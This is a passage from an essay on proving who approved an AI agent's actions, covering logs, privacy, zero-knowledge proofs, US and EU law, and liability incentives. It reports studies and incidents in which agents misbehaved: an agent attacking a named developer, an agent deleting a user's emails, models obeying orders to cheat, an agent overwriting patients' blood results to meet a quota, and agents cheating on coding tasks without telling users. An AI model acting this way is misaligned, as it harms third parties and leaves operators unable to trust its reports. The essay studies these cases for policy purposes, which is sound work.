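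Courts are unlikely to calculate like this. In *R v Adams* (1996), English appeal judges objected to teaching a jury the formula. The calculation is still a good check on intuition, particularly the feeling that a thousand innocent messages must count for a lot. It covers only orders, so an operator with odds of 67.5 may still have approved the act through a general permission.

### Which combination suits whom

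A hobbyist with an agent like MJ Rathbun needs a cheap method that runs without attention. The most valuable step is to use one model provider, through an account that serves only this agent, and to keep the ID of every call so that the provider can later confirm the list. Switching between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, leaves gaps that an accuser will point to. The hobbyist should also keep the agent's personality file on a code host that records when each version arrived, and give the agent its own accounts and access tokens that have narrow permissions. Depositing the log's latest hash once a day costs very little.

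The operator should also end his instructions with "do nothing else" instead of "everything else is fair game", and require the agent to ask before it publishes anything about a named person. If something goes wrong, he should save a snapshot of the machine before shutting it down. This would not meet the standard that Sardianos and colleagues set for naming a culprit, but it would have given Shambaugh far more evidence than one version of SOUL.md.

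A company should deal with access tokens first, because they can prevent the harm as well as document it. Each agent should have short-lived credentials for one environment, and the company should search its disks for old tokens that allow more. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a production volume, should require a human's signature on that exact action. The company also needs transcripts that an outside investigator can fetch directly from its model provider, and a second recorder controlled by people who do not run the agents. It should also sign and timestamp a list of the channels through which employees may instruct agents.

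To apply Murdoch and Anderson's second principle, the company could give an outsider the records of a harmless task once a year and ask her who approved it. If she can't tell, nobody will be able to tell after an incident either.

Someone who makes payments through an agent has less control over the records and should rely mainly on narrow limits. If the shop accepts mandates, the user should sign one that names the item and the shop, sets a maximum price including delivery, and expires within a few hours, and should keep the signed receipt. The user should also save chats with the agent, since they may be the only record of a wish that no constraint can express. A user who only wants the agent to search should not sign a mandate or give the agent a saved card, a shop login or access to the bank account. Where banks hold customers responsible for whatever an outside agent does, the user may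 not get the money back even with a perfect record. If an unwanted payment goes through, an American customer should tell the bank within two days and state in writing that the agent may no longer use the account.

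## What the records cost in privacy

An operator who denies giving an order needs a complete record of what he told the agent, preferably with a copy held by someone else. The same record can reveal his finances, his employees' working habits and the private letters of people who have never heard of his agent. He gives up this privacy as soon as he starts the log, even if the dispute it is meant for never happens.

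### Whose privacy is at stake

People write to an agent the way they would talk to an assistant, so an operator's messages may mention his money, his health and what he thinks of his clients. In a company, the log also includes the employees who instruct the agent. A record of how long an approval screen stayed open could show that nobody read the terms, but it would also let a manager rank employees by how quickly they approve things.

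The people whose messages an agent reads have the least say over its records. Summer Yue's agent was working in her inbox when it began deleting emails, so a full transcript could include letters from anyone who had written to her. A log may also contain information about the person the agent harmed. The agent MJ Rathbun researched Shambaugh before attacking him, so a complete log would include whatever it had collected about him. An operator who gave that log to an insurer would spread the material further.

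Logs also put sensitive data at risk of leaking because they store it a second time. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes the log as a "shadow database" next to the real one. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists several recent leaks. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret access keys, open to the internet without a password. Data brokers reportedly sold searchable chatbot transcripts that browser extensions had collected, some of which contained patient information that healthcare workers had typed in.

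### What each design exposes

| Design | What it contains | Who sees it without a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Signed intent record | A few limits on one task, such as a shop, an item and an expiry time | The shop and the payment companies |
| Delegation token | The operator's account, the agent's identifier, and the permitted actions and times | The service that issues or accepts it |
| Interaction log | Every message, file, email and web page that passed through the agent | Whoever keeps the log, often including the model provider |

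A signed intent record exposes the least information. AP2's payment mandate goes only to the companies that handle the money, so a shop selling sneakers for $199 shouldn't learn that the customer was willing to pay up to $200.

A token reveals little that the service wouldn't learn from the agent's requests anyway. But its scope can still reveal sensitive information, for instance by naming a private repository called "layoffs-2027".

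The log exposes nearly everything, but an operator can't avoid this by keeping only mandates and tokens, because they don't show what he typed.

### Why a denial reveals more than an order

Suppose a log has 1,024 entries, and an outsider has held the root of its Merkle tree since before the harm. One entry is a message from the operator telling the agent to publish something cruel. Anyone who has the log can prove to the outsider that it contains this message by showing the message and ten hashes (320 bytes with SHA-256), without revealing the other 1,023 entries.

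Proving a prohibition reveals just as little. The operator shows only the message that ruled out personal attacks and its ten hashes.

To prove that he gave no order, the operator has to reveal all 200 of his messages or let somebody examine them. He must also show that none of the other 824 entries is a message from him under a false label. One way is to hash each entry's type and content separately, so that he can reveal all 1,024 types while keeping the contents of those 824 entries hidden. A dishonest recorder could still label an order as a web page, so somebody must check the types against a copy that the operator doesn't control.

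Opening a random sample does not help much. If there is one order among the 200 messages and an investigator opens 20 of them, she will miss it nine times out of ten. She would have to open 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling works well for measuring something common, such as how often an agent makes mistakes, but a single order would disprove the operator's denial.

The messages alone may not be enough. An operator's "yes" can't be understood without the agent's question, which may quote a customer's email, so opening 200 messages can easily require opening 300 entries.

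The operator could prove some narrow negatives while revealing less. Software could make an alphabetical index of every word he used and put it in a second tree. To prove that he never typed "Shambaugh", he would show that "shallow" and "shame" are next to each other in the index. This would reveal only those two harmless words and at most a couple of dozen hashes, but the proof works only if somebody has checked that the index is complete. It also can't rule out an order that omits the name, such as "Go after the guy who closed your request."

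### Showing only part of a record

Selective disclosure means showing parts of a signed record while hiding the rest, without invalidating the signature. To allow this, the signer hashes each field separately and signs the list of hashes. The holder can later reveal one field, and anyone can hash it and find the result in the signed list.

Plain hashes would not hide the other fields very well. An approval prompt usually has two possible answers, so a stranger with the hash can compute the hashes of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The remedy is to add a salt, a long random number that the recorder generates for each field:

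c = H(salt, field)

The value c is called a commitment. Nobody can work out the field from c without the salt, and the recorder can't later find a different field that gives the same c. The hash chains and trees described earlier also need salts, because many log entries are short and easy to guess.

Selective disclosure suits mandates well but is much less useful for logs. An operator whose agent bought a television could reveal the item and expiry time in his mandate and keep his other limits private. But an operator who shows 199 harmless messages from a log and hides one will probably raise more suspicion than if he had shown nothing, because people can see how many entries are hidden.

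If the operator salts the hashes he deposits while the agent works, outsiders learn how many entries there are and roughly when he deposited them, but not what they contain. He needs to reveal the contents only if there is a dispute, but until then he has to keep both the messages and the salts.

Keeping the operator's messages in a separate log reduces how much of the record anyone has to open. MJ Rathbun's operator sent mostly one-line replies, so a log of his messages would have been short, and it would have left out the web pages and other people's comments that the agent read. But the log would also need to include his file edits, and it may still contain third parties' information if operators paste other people's emails into their messages.

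### Letting a neutral examiner read it

The operator can show his messages to an examiner whom both sides accept, instead of to his accuser. She reads everything and answers one question, such as whether any message told the agent to write about a named person. Courts already use similar arrangements. In the Heppner case, described below, the prosecutors agreed to set the defendant's AI conversations aside unread until the judge had ruled on them.

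It would be better still if nobody had to read the messages. Chiesa and colleagues studied whether this is possible when the answer depends on somebody's judgement. In one of their examples, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's view of the employee's medical records. The employer should learn the answer without seeing the records.

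There is a proof that no general method lets an employer verify what the physician said without seeing the records. Roughly, the employer can't trust the employee's account of the physician's answer, so the employer has to ask the physician directly, and the question contains the records. This holds even if the employer spends far longer on checking. The proof replaces the physician with a mathematical stand-in that gives random answers, so it rules out a method that works in every case but leaves open methods for particular kinds of question.

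The physician can solve this problem by signing each answer. The employee can then prove that a genuine answer supports the conclusion, and the employer learns nothing more. For an operator, the examiner would have the physician's role. If she finds no order, she can sign a statement containing the root of the log's Merkle tree and her conclusion. The accuser, the insurer and the court can check her signature without reading any of the messages.

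The signer still sees everything, and Chiesa and colleagues note that others must trust her to sign only genuine answers and to protect her key. A language model on protected hardware could read the messages instead, but it might misjudge one, and a dishonest operator could word his orders to mislead it.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works well for statements about numbers. In Gopalakrishna's example, an agent has to show that a client's order is worth no more than 10 million dollars without revealing that it is worth 7.35 million. The agent first commits to the amount v:

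C = vG + rH

G and H are fixed public points on a mathematical curve, and r is a random number that hides v. Anyone can then compute

cap·G − C = (cap − v)G − rH

which is a commitment to the difference between the cap and the amount. The agent proves that both v and cap − v lie between 0 and 2³² − 1, counted in cents. Here the difference is 265 million cents, so the proof succeeds. If the order were worth 12.5 million dollars, the difference would be negative. In this kind of arithmetic, a negative number turns into an enormous one, far outside the range, and the agent could not produce a valid proof.

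An operator could use the same method to show that every spending limit he had ever given his agent was at most 50 dollars, without revealing the limits. If the log contained every limit, this would prove that he had not approved a purchase of 80 dollars.

In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) present a prototype that covers a whole plan. The agent commits to a plan and proves that the plan satisfies a fixed policy, while keeping the plan and some of its own attributes private. They stress that the proof reveals nothing about the agent's intent and cannot ensure that the agent then carries out the same plan.

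Proving what a language model concluded takes far more computation. Software first has to rewrite the model's calculations as algebraic constraints. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a single matrix multiplication, the operation that largely makes up a language model, becomes many constraints. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the computation required for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, using a system called zkLLM.

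| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden 32-bit number is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes | Gopalakrishna |
| A hidden plan satisfies a fixed policy | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández |
| Llama-2-7B produced a particular output | 388 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

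The times come from different computers, and those for the plan include starting the program, so only the large differences mean much. If an operator used Llama-2-7B to classify his 200 messages, proving the results one at a time would take almost 22 hours. That might be acceptable for one lawsuit, but not for routine use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a much faster method, in which checking takes about 12 milliseconds. It relies on an assumption about how models differ internally instead of on standard cryptography, and it discloses some of the model's internal values, which might reveal part of the message.

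Even a proof that was easy to produce would show only that the model's output was "not an order". Whether "respond how you want" amounts to an order is a matter of judgement, and Gopalakrishna accepts that such judgements cannot be turned into provable statements. Similarly, Gabbay (2026) notes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that a certificate that an action meets a formal policy does not show that the policy is the right one.

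A proof, like a hash chain, covers only the data that somebody put into it. Gopalakrishna considers this the main limitation of such systems, more serious than the cost, and proposes using protected hardware to certify where the data came from. So far he has tested the certification only with a simulated authority. The simplest solution for an operator would be for the model provider to run the check on its own copies of the data.

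Gopalakrishna notes that some information still leaks, because observers can see who asked for which check and when. If an operator suddenly proves 50 times in a week that he never mentioned a certain company, people may guess why.

### Deleting the records

Deleting logs soon is the simplest way to protect privacy, because a deleted log cannot leak. But the operator may need the logs to defend himself later. Californians have a year to sue for libel, so an operator who deletes his messages after 30 days may have no evidence left when he is sued. Once he can reasonably foresee a lawsuit in the United States, he has a duty to preserve what he still has.

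Deletion also breaks a hash chain unless the designer has planned for it. The designer can encrypt each entry with its own key and build the chain from the encrypted text. To delete an entry, the operator destroys its key. The unreadable text stays in place, so the hashes still match, and every backup of that entry becomes unreadable too. An investigator can see that an entry existed at 10:05 but not what it contained.

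Destroying a key makes its log entry unreadable, which is a problem if the entry contains the order for the harmful action. An operator could destroy that key and say that he was protecting a customer's privacy. To make this harder, he could split each key among three people in advance, so that any two of them can rebuild it. He could then neither open nor delete an entry alone. None of this affects copies that the model provider holds.

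### Who can demand the records

The provider's copies are an operator's best evidence, but third parties can sometimes obtain them. For example, The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output in case it turned out to be relevant. The order covered even conversations that users had deleted, and the users were not parties to the case.

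According to TechRound, an order that the judge signed on 9 October ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. Willison (2025) noted that logs OpenAI had already saved stayed available to the parties, and that the company still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

On 5 January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders that OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million conversation logs with users' identities removed, out of the tens of billions it keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March another order added 88 million older output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

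In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they also complained that the sample of 20 million was too heavily redacted to use. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

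The argument about redactions would be worse in a dispute about an agent. A copyright plaintiff mostly needs to know whether ChatGPT reproduced an article, and can do without the user's name. But someone who wants to know whether an operator ordered an attack on her needs the names, because a logged instruction to "write about [redacted]" could refer to anybody.

### Whether AI conversations are privileged

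American law protects some communications from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. In 2026 courts disagreed about how far either protects conversations with an AI model.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a defendant's conversations with Claude. Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out his defence after he learned that he was a target of the investigation. Federal agents found about 31 documents recording these conversations when they searched his home. The judge denied privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to pass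 conversations to others, and Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude at his lawyer's direction. The work product doctrine did not apply because his lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents, which did not reflect their strategy.

Other courts have been more protective. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists two of them:

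- In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. It treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so using it did not give up her protection.
- In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado held that work product protection can cover AI-assisted preparation by someone without a lawyer, though the plaintiff had to name the tool he had used.

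A Texas court also found that privilege covered consulting ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (גיל, 2026), a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. These rulings do not bind other courts, and they may differ partly because Heppner had lawyers and acted without them, while the plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado were doing their own legal work.

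None of these rulings would protect an operator's ordinary instructions to his agent, because telling an agent to fix bugs has nothing to do with legal advice. The other side may also get to read what he types after the harm, such as a question to the agent about whether he can be sued for what it did. Rakoff also held that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him when he shared it with Claude. On that reasoning, an operator who lets an agent read his inbox may lose the privilege for his lawyer's emails too.

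### Keeping and deleting under European law

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically. Deployers, the companies that use these systems, must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

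These logs may not help much in proving that the operator did not approve an action. The Act covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which need not include every instruction from the operator. Gopalakrishna adds that the Act requires systems to be able to keep logs but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. An agent that submits bug fixes would not normally count as high-risk.

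Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep them no longer than necessary. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. A customer whose email an agent read could therefore ask the company to remove the email from its log.

The company can refuse to delete the data if the law requires it to keep them or if it needs them to bring or defend a legal claim. These exceptions should cover the log of an agent that has already harmed somebody. They are a much weaker reason for keeping every customer's emails for ten years in case an agent does something wrong. A company that relies on them for this ought to be able to explain why it needs the full text and for how long.

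A reasonable compromise might be to keep complete logs for six months to a year and then destroy the keys to everything except the operator's own messages and the entries in any dispute. The salted hashes could be kept longer. Regulators may still treat a hash as personal data while somebody has the salt and the text, so the company should destroy the salts as well. Nobody can delete anything from a public blockchain, so the company should put only the root of a whole hash tree on one.

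EU law already encourages proofs that avoid the conflict. Gopalakrishna points out that the 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a fact about somebody without seeing the underlying data. A company could keep such a proof after deleting the data. But it has to decide what to prove before deleting the data, when it can't know which order an injured person will accuse it of giving.

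### The American bill that lets users delete

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced as S. 5051 in July 2026, lets the user decide whether an agent keeps its records. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a release from his office, describes the act as a way to give trusted agents secure access to large online platforms while making them act in their users' interests. According to *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from his office, agents must give the user the real-time records mentioned earlier unless the user has told the agent to delete them.

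The discussion draft that preceded the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is more detailed and bars agents from using or keeping a user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. Contracts and terms of service cannot waive its duties. Someone who runs an agent only for personal use counts as its provider, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC and make sure the agent kept the records. The draft covers only agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers.

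The required records cover "actions taken on the user's behalf", not the user's instructions. They would show that an agent bought a shirt, but not that the user had told it only to look for one. The records must be available to the user, but an injured person would have to get them through a lawsuit, and by then the user might have deleted them.

The right to delete records protects privacy, because without it an agent would build up a permanent record of everything its user had bought, read and posted. But users have to decide what to delete before they know what they will need. Someone who clears the records every month will have deleted the evidence about an unwanted purchase he notices six weeks later, while the shop still has its record of the order.

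The draft's records clause does not require the agent to record deletions. If the agent recorded them and kept a salted hash of what it had deleted, an investigator could at least tell whether the user had cleared a whole month as usual or had removed a single entry the day after the harm.

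## Whether proof of non-approval rewards careless delegation

If an operator can escape liability by proving that he did not approve a harmful action, he has a reason to approve as little as possible. He can give his agent a broad goal, tell it not to consult him, and never read its reports. If the agent then harms somebody, he can truthfully show that his log contains no order for the act and that no signed permission mentions it, even though he did less work than a careful operator.

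A careless operator who doesn't want the harm but makes no effort to prevent it could use this defence, and so could a calculating one who wants the profit from the harm but avoids saying so. MJ Rathbun's operator told his agent to respond how it wanted and not to ask him. He would have left much the same messages whether he was careless or calculating.

### Cheating without giving the order

The best evidence on calculating operators comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. In the main task, participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported each result. They earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

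| Who reported, and how | What the participant had to do | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | State which number to report for each of the six results | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

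The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Participants who set rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 2, while those who used the dial could leave the specifics to the machine.

The 15% is a strict count, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a cheat. Participants could earn at most 60 cents from their ten rolls, and nobody threatened to hold them liable. The experiment therefore measures how much easier people find it to cheat when they don't have to say so, but not the effect of a legal excuse, which would presumably add to the temptation.

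Operators usually instruct agents in words, and the results were milder for instructions of that kind. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, they said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. In a second task, participants could hide income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended their machines to declare 82.9% of their income and their human agents to declare 85.0%.

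Instructions in words can still hint at what a person wants. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A log of that instruction would contain no order to lie. Agne Kajackaite, an economist who was not involved in the research, told the magazine that lying may damage people's self-image less when they merely nudge someone else to do it.

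Köbis and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret them. A legal excuse for operators who did not approve a harmful action would push them towards those interfaces.

### Whether agents take the hint

A hint is useful only if the agent acts on it. In the original experiments, machines readily complied with explicit orders to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports compliance rates of 93% for GPT-4 and 42% for human agents in the die-roll task, and 61% and 26% in the tax task. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. All of these models are now several generations old.

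Newer models differ widely in whether they obey harmful instructions. *I must delete the evidence*, an April 2026 paper, tested whether agents would suppress evidence of fraud and violence when told to do so for a company's profit. It reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, Kimi K2 Thinking obeyed half the time, and GLM 4.7 always obeyed.

Refusing an order is different from resisting pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 office-like scenarios in which an agent can meet a target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have blood results just above the limit, and the agent can edit their files. One model declared the 25 results data entry errors and overwrote them.

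Each scenario has two versions of the prompt, one with an explicit demand for the result and one that only mentions how much depends on it. Neither tells the agent to break the rule. Across the 12 models, the average rate of deliberate violations was about 33% with the explicit demand and 29% without it. A calculating operator therefore loses little by being vague. GPT-5.5 broke rules in more runs with the vaguer prompt (25% against 17.5%), but the difference is only three runs out of 40. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in either version, and Grok 4.20 broke rules in 63% of its runs overall.

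Such agents often don't tell the operator what they have done. In autumn 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models cheated in 264 attempts altogether, and only 72 of those ended with a clear explanation of the problem to the user. An operator who reads only the agent's final message could therefore honestly say that he didn't know what the agent had done.

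An operator can do a good deal to prevent this with almost no effort. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had been told to keep going until they finished the job, in 97 scenarios where finishing meant breaking a rule. Agents broke the rule 43.6% of the time when it was in one of the organisation's internal documents, but 8.5% of the time when the user stated it. In 98.3% of the violations of a document's rule, the agent had already displayed the rule, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. Without the instruction to keep going, agents broke the document's rule 32.2% of the time, so an operator who tells an agent not to give up makes violations more likely.

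An agent may still break a rule that its operator has stated. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to a task can reduce cheating substantially but does not reliably prevent it.

### Who gets the blame

People blame operators less for vague instructions than for explicit ones, so vagueness can help as a defence. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. Participants rated how much they blamed the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

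| What the user did | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told it only to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Did neither, and the AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user no more for setting the goal than for having nothing to do with the hack. Another group read about the same vague instruction, but with the AI described as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. They blamed him even less, at 28.2. A defence lawyer might therefore prefer to describe an agent as a collection of parts.

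The user in the story who asked only for money had an innocent goal, so participants had good reason to give him lower blame ratings than a user who ordered a crime. The experiment did not include a user who hoped for a hack and deliberately did not mention it. In a real case, that user's records could be identical to the innocent user's.

An older laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), tested blame with real money. In Germany, 149 people solved puzzles, and each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide a third person's payment. The third person could reward or punish the choice by up to 4 euros. After a failure, people who had relied on a machine received about 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves, while delegating to another human brought no significant advantage. The machine effect was small and only just statistically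 significant. Participants didn't seem to expect it, because they did not delegate significantly more often to machines (56%) than to humans (46%).

People who want to avoid explaining themselves may still find delegation attractive. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed at least 20% of their decisions in each situation to an AI, and over half of their decisions about whether to trust somebody. Those who delegated did not have to write a justification, so some may have done it to save effort, which is the motive of a careless operator rather than a calculating one.

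A court can't leave the blame with the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign it. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents among the victim, the user, the company that offered the AI system, and the system itself. Of the jurors whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

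In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the system, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of all of it going to the company. Part of this is arithmetic, since all the remaining shares grow if a juror scales them up to 100%. But in 26 cases, more shifted to the user or the victim than scaling would explain. One juror had put 10% of the fault on the victim and 15% on the system, and then raised the victim's share to 25%. With a loss of $100,000, that would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 in most states. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, the victim would get nothing either way.

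Blaming the agent is therefore risky for an operator. The user's share rose in 48 of the 97 cases, but the victim's rose in 40, and the worst outcome is for the excuse to leave the injured person paying.

### What different rules reward

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent might cause $10,000 of harm. The probability is 6% if the operator takes no care. For $300, the operator can write narrow limits, issue a narrow token and read the agent's reports, which cuts the probability to 1%.

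Without care, the expected harm is 6% of $10,000, or $600. With care, it is $100. Taking care costs $300 and prevents $500 of expected harm, so someone who had to bear all the costs would do it. Judge Learned Hand used the same comparison to define carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Courts usually have to guess at the numbers, but *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's own risk assessments can be used as evidence of them. If an agent logs a warning before it acts and the operator ignores it, the log may therefore help show that the operator was careless.

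What the operator actually does depends on how much of the harm he expects to pay for.

| Rule | Operator's expected cost with care | Without care | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-approval excuses him fully | $300 | $0 | Skip care |
| Strict liability: he pays for any harm | $300 + $100 = $400 | $600 | Take care |
| He pays only if he was careless, and evidence is perfect | $300 | $600 | Take care |
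| The same, but the victim can prove carelessness only with probability *q* | $300 | $600 × *q* | Take care if *q* is above one half |

In the first row, the operator saves $300 by skipping care, and strangers bear $500 more in expected harm. An excuse can reward carelessness in this way even if it sometimes fails. If it defeats strict liability with probability *x*, care reduces the operator's expected payment by $500 × (1 − *x*), which is less than the $300 cost of care once *x* is above 40%.

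The two rules that work with perfect evidence differ in who bears the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the careful operator pays for the harm from the 1% of jobs that still go wrong, which averages $100 per job. If he is liable only for carelessness, the victims bear that loss. The rule also affects whether he uses an agent at all. If a job is worth $350 to him and care costs $300, he will use an agent when he is liable only for carelessness but not under strict liability, because the job's full cost, including the harm to others, is $400.

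The last row probably resembles current law most closely. Krook explains that *q* may be low because an agent can make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and a victim has to show that the operator could have foreseen the harmful one. This should get easier as the dangers become better known, for example through a published finding that a model breaks rules in 63% of pressured runs. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products from the middle of the twentieth century partly because customers found it so hard to prove carelessness. The courts later moved back towards a test of reasonable care for faulty designs and missing warnings.

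Strict liability also fails to encourage care if the operator can't pay the full damages. Suppose he has only $2,000. Taking care costs $300 and leaves a 1% chance of losing the $2,000, for an expected loss of $320. Without care, the chance is 6% and the expected loss is $120, so he skips it. Care is cheaper for him only if he has more than $6,000. Hobbyists, students and companies set up with no money of their own may all fall below such a threshold.

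### When the log shows carelessness

A good reply to this worry is that a complete log proving the operator gave no order also shows what he did instead, such as giving vague instructions, leaving warnings unopened and approving 40 prompts in two minutes. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. In the model, good records raise *q* towards 1, which makes care worthwhile.

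But the operator decides whether to keep the log. Suppose a victim can always prove carelessness with a log, but only 30% of the time without one. A careless operator then expects to pay $600 if he keeps a log and $180 if he doesn't. Taking care would cost $300, so his cheapest option is to skip both the care and the log, and he can say he kept no log for privacy reasons.

Courts could respond with an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have had it. Suppose this raises a careless operator's chance of losing without a log to 90%, so he expects to pay $540. Most careful operators who kept no log would also lose their cases. They pay $300 for care and expect to pay 90% of the remaining $100, for a total of $390. If keeping a log costs $50 in money and trouble, a careful operator who keeps one pays $350, which is now the cheapest option.

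The existing American rule is narrower than this. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a party only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule also covers only records the party already had a duty to preserve. Wiping an agent's machine after a victim has complained might qualify, but never having kept a log would not.

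*Acting with AI*, a June 2026 paper on liability for agents, argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. In its view, logs that are inadequate, unprotected against tampering or selectively kept should count as evidence of a defective design, and can shift the burden of proof to whoever was best placed to preserve the record.

This seems right for a company that runs agents with access to other people's money or data, but harsh on somebody who has never heard of a hash chain. A fairer version might depend on the software's defaults. If the software keeps a log unless the user turns it off, a missing log means that somebody chose not to keep it, and a court can reasonably ask why. The inference should count against the developer first if the software deletes its own logs after a day, as OpenClaw does with some of them.

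The privacy objection has some force, but it is a better argument for limiting who can read a log than for keeping no log at all. Salted hashes let an operator keep the text private until there is a dispute.

### An excuse that the operator has to earn

Lawmakers could also keep non-approval as an excuse but restrict it to operators who had tried to prevent the harm. An operator who relied on it would have to prove, with records from before the incident, that he had

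- told the agent what it could not do, or limited it to a list of permitted actions
- given it no more access than the job needed
- required a human's approval for actions that nobody can undo
- read the agent's reports and responded to its warnings

In effect, this is liability for carelessness with the burden of proof on the operator. An operator without records cannot meet the conditions, so no separate rule about missing logs is needed. The results from *Unfinished-Bench* suggest that the first condition matters in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes how imprecise instructions can cause damage even when nobody means any harm, such as when an agent deletes the wrong code branch or restarts the wrong system.

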